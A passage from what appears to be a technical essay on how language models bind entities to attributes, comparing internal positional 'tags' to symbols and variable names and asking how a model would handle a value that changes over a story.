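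| Compiled production system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tag easily meets Newell's definition of a symbol, which requires only that having the symbol gives the system access to something else. A tag also meets part of Gallistel and King's demand for addresses, because it is separate from the content it leads to, and a model can copy it to another position and use it there later.

In other respects, a tag is less like a variable name than the word "Bob" is. A programmer chooses variable names and can use them in any order, whereas a model seems to assign tags by order of mention. The text never contains the tags, so a question can't refer to one directly. As with the positional mechanism, the model first has to match the name in the question with one in the story. If both characters were called Bob, the model couldn't tell them apart at this step, even if their tags were distinct.

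The binding experiments also don't show what happens when a value changes. Suppose Carla fills the cup with coffee, empties it and fills it with tea. If the model copies the tags of Carla and the cup to both drinks, the first lookup will find two matches, just as an induction head finds both the 5 and the 7 in x 5 x 7 x. To answer "tea", the model would need tags that distinguish the two fillings, or a bias toward the later one.
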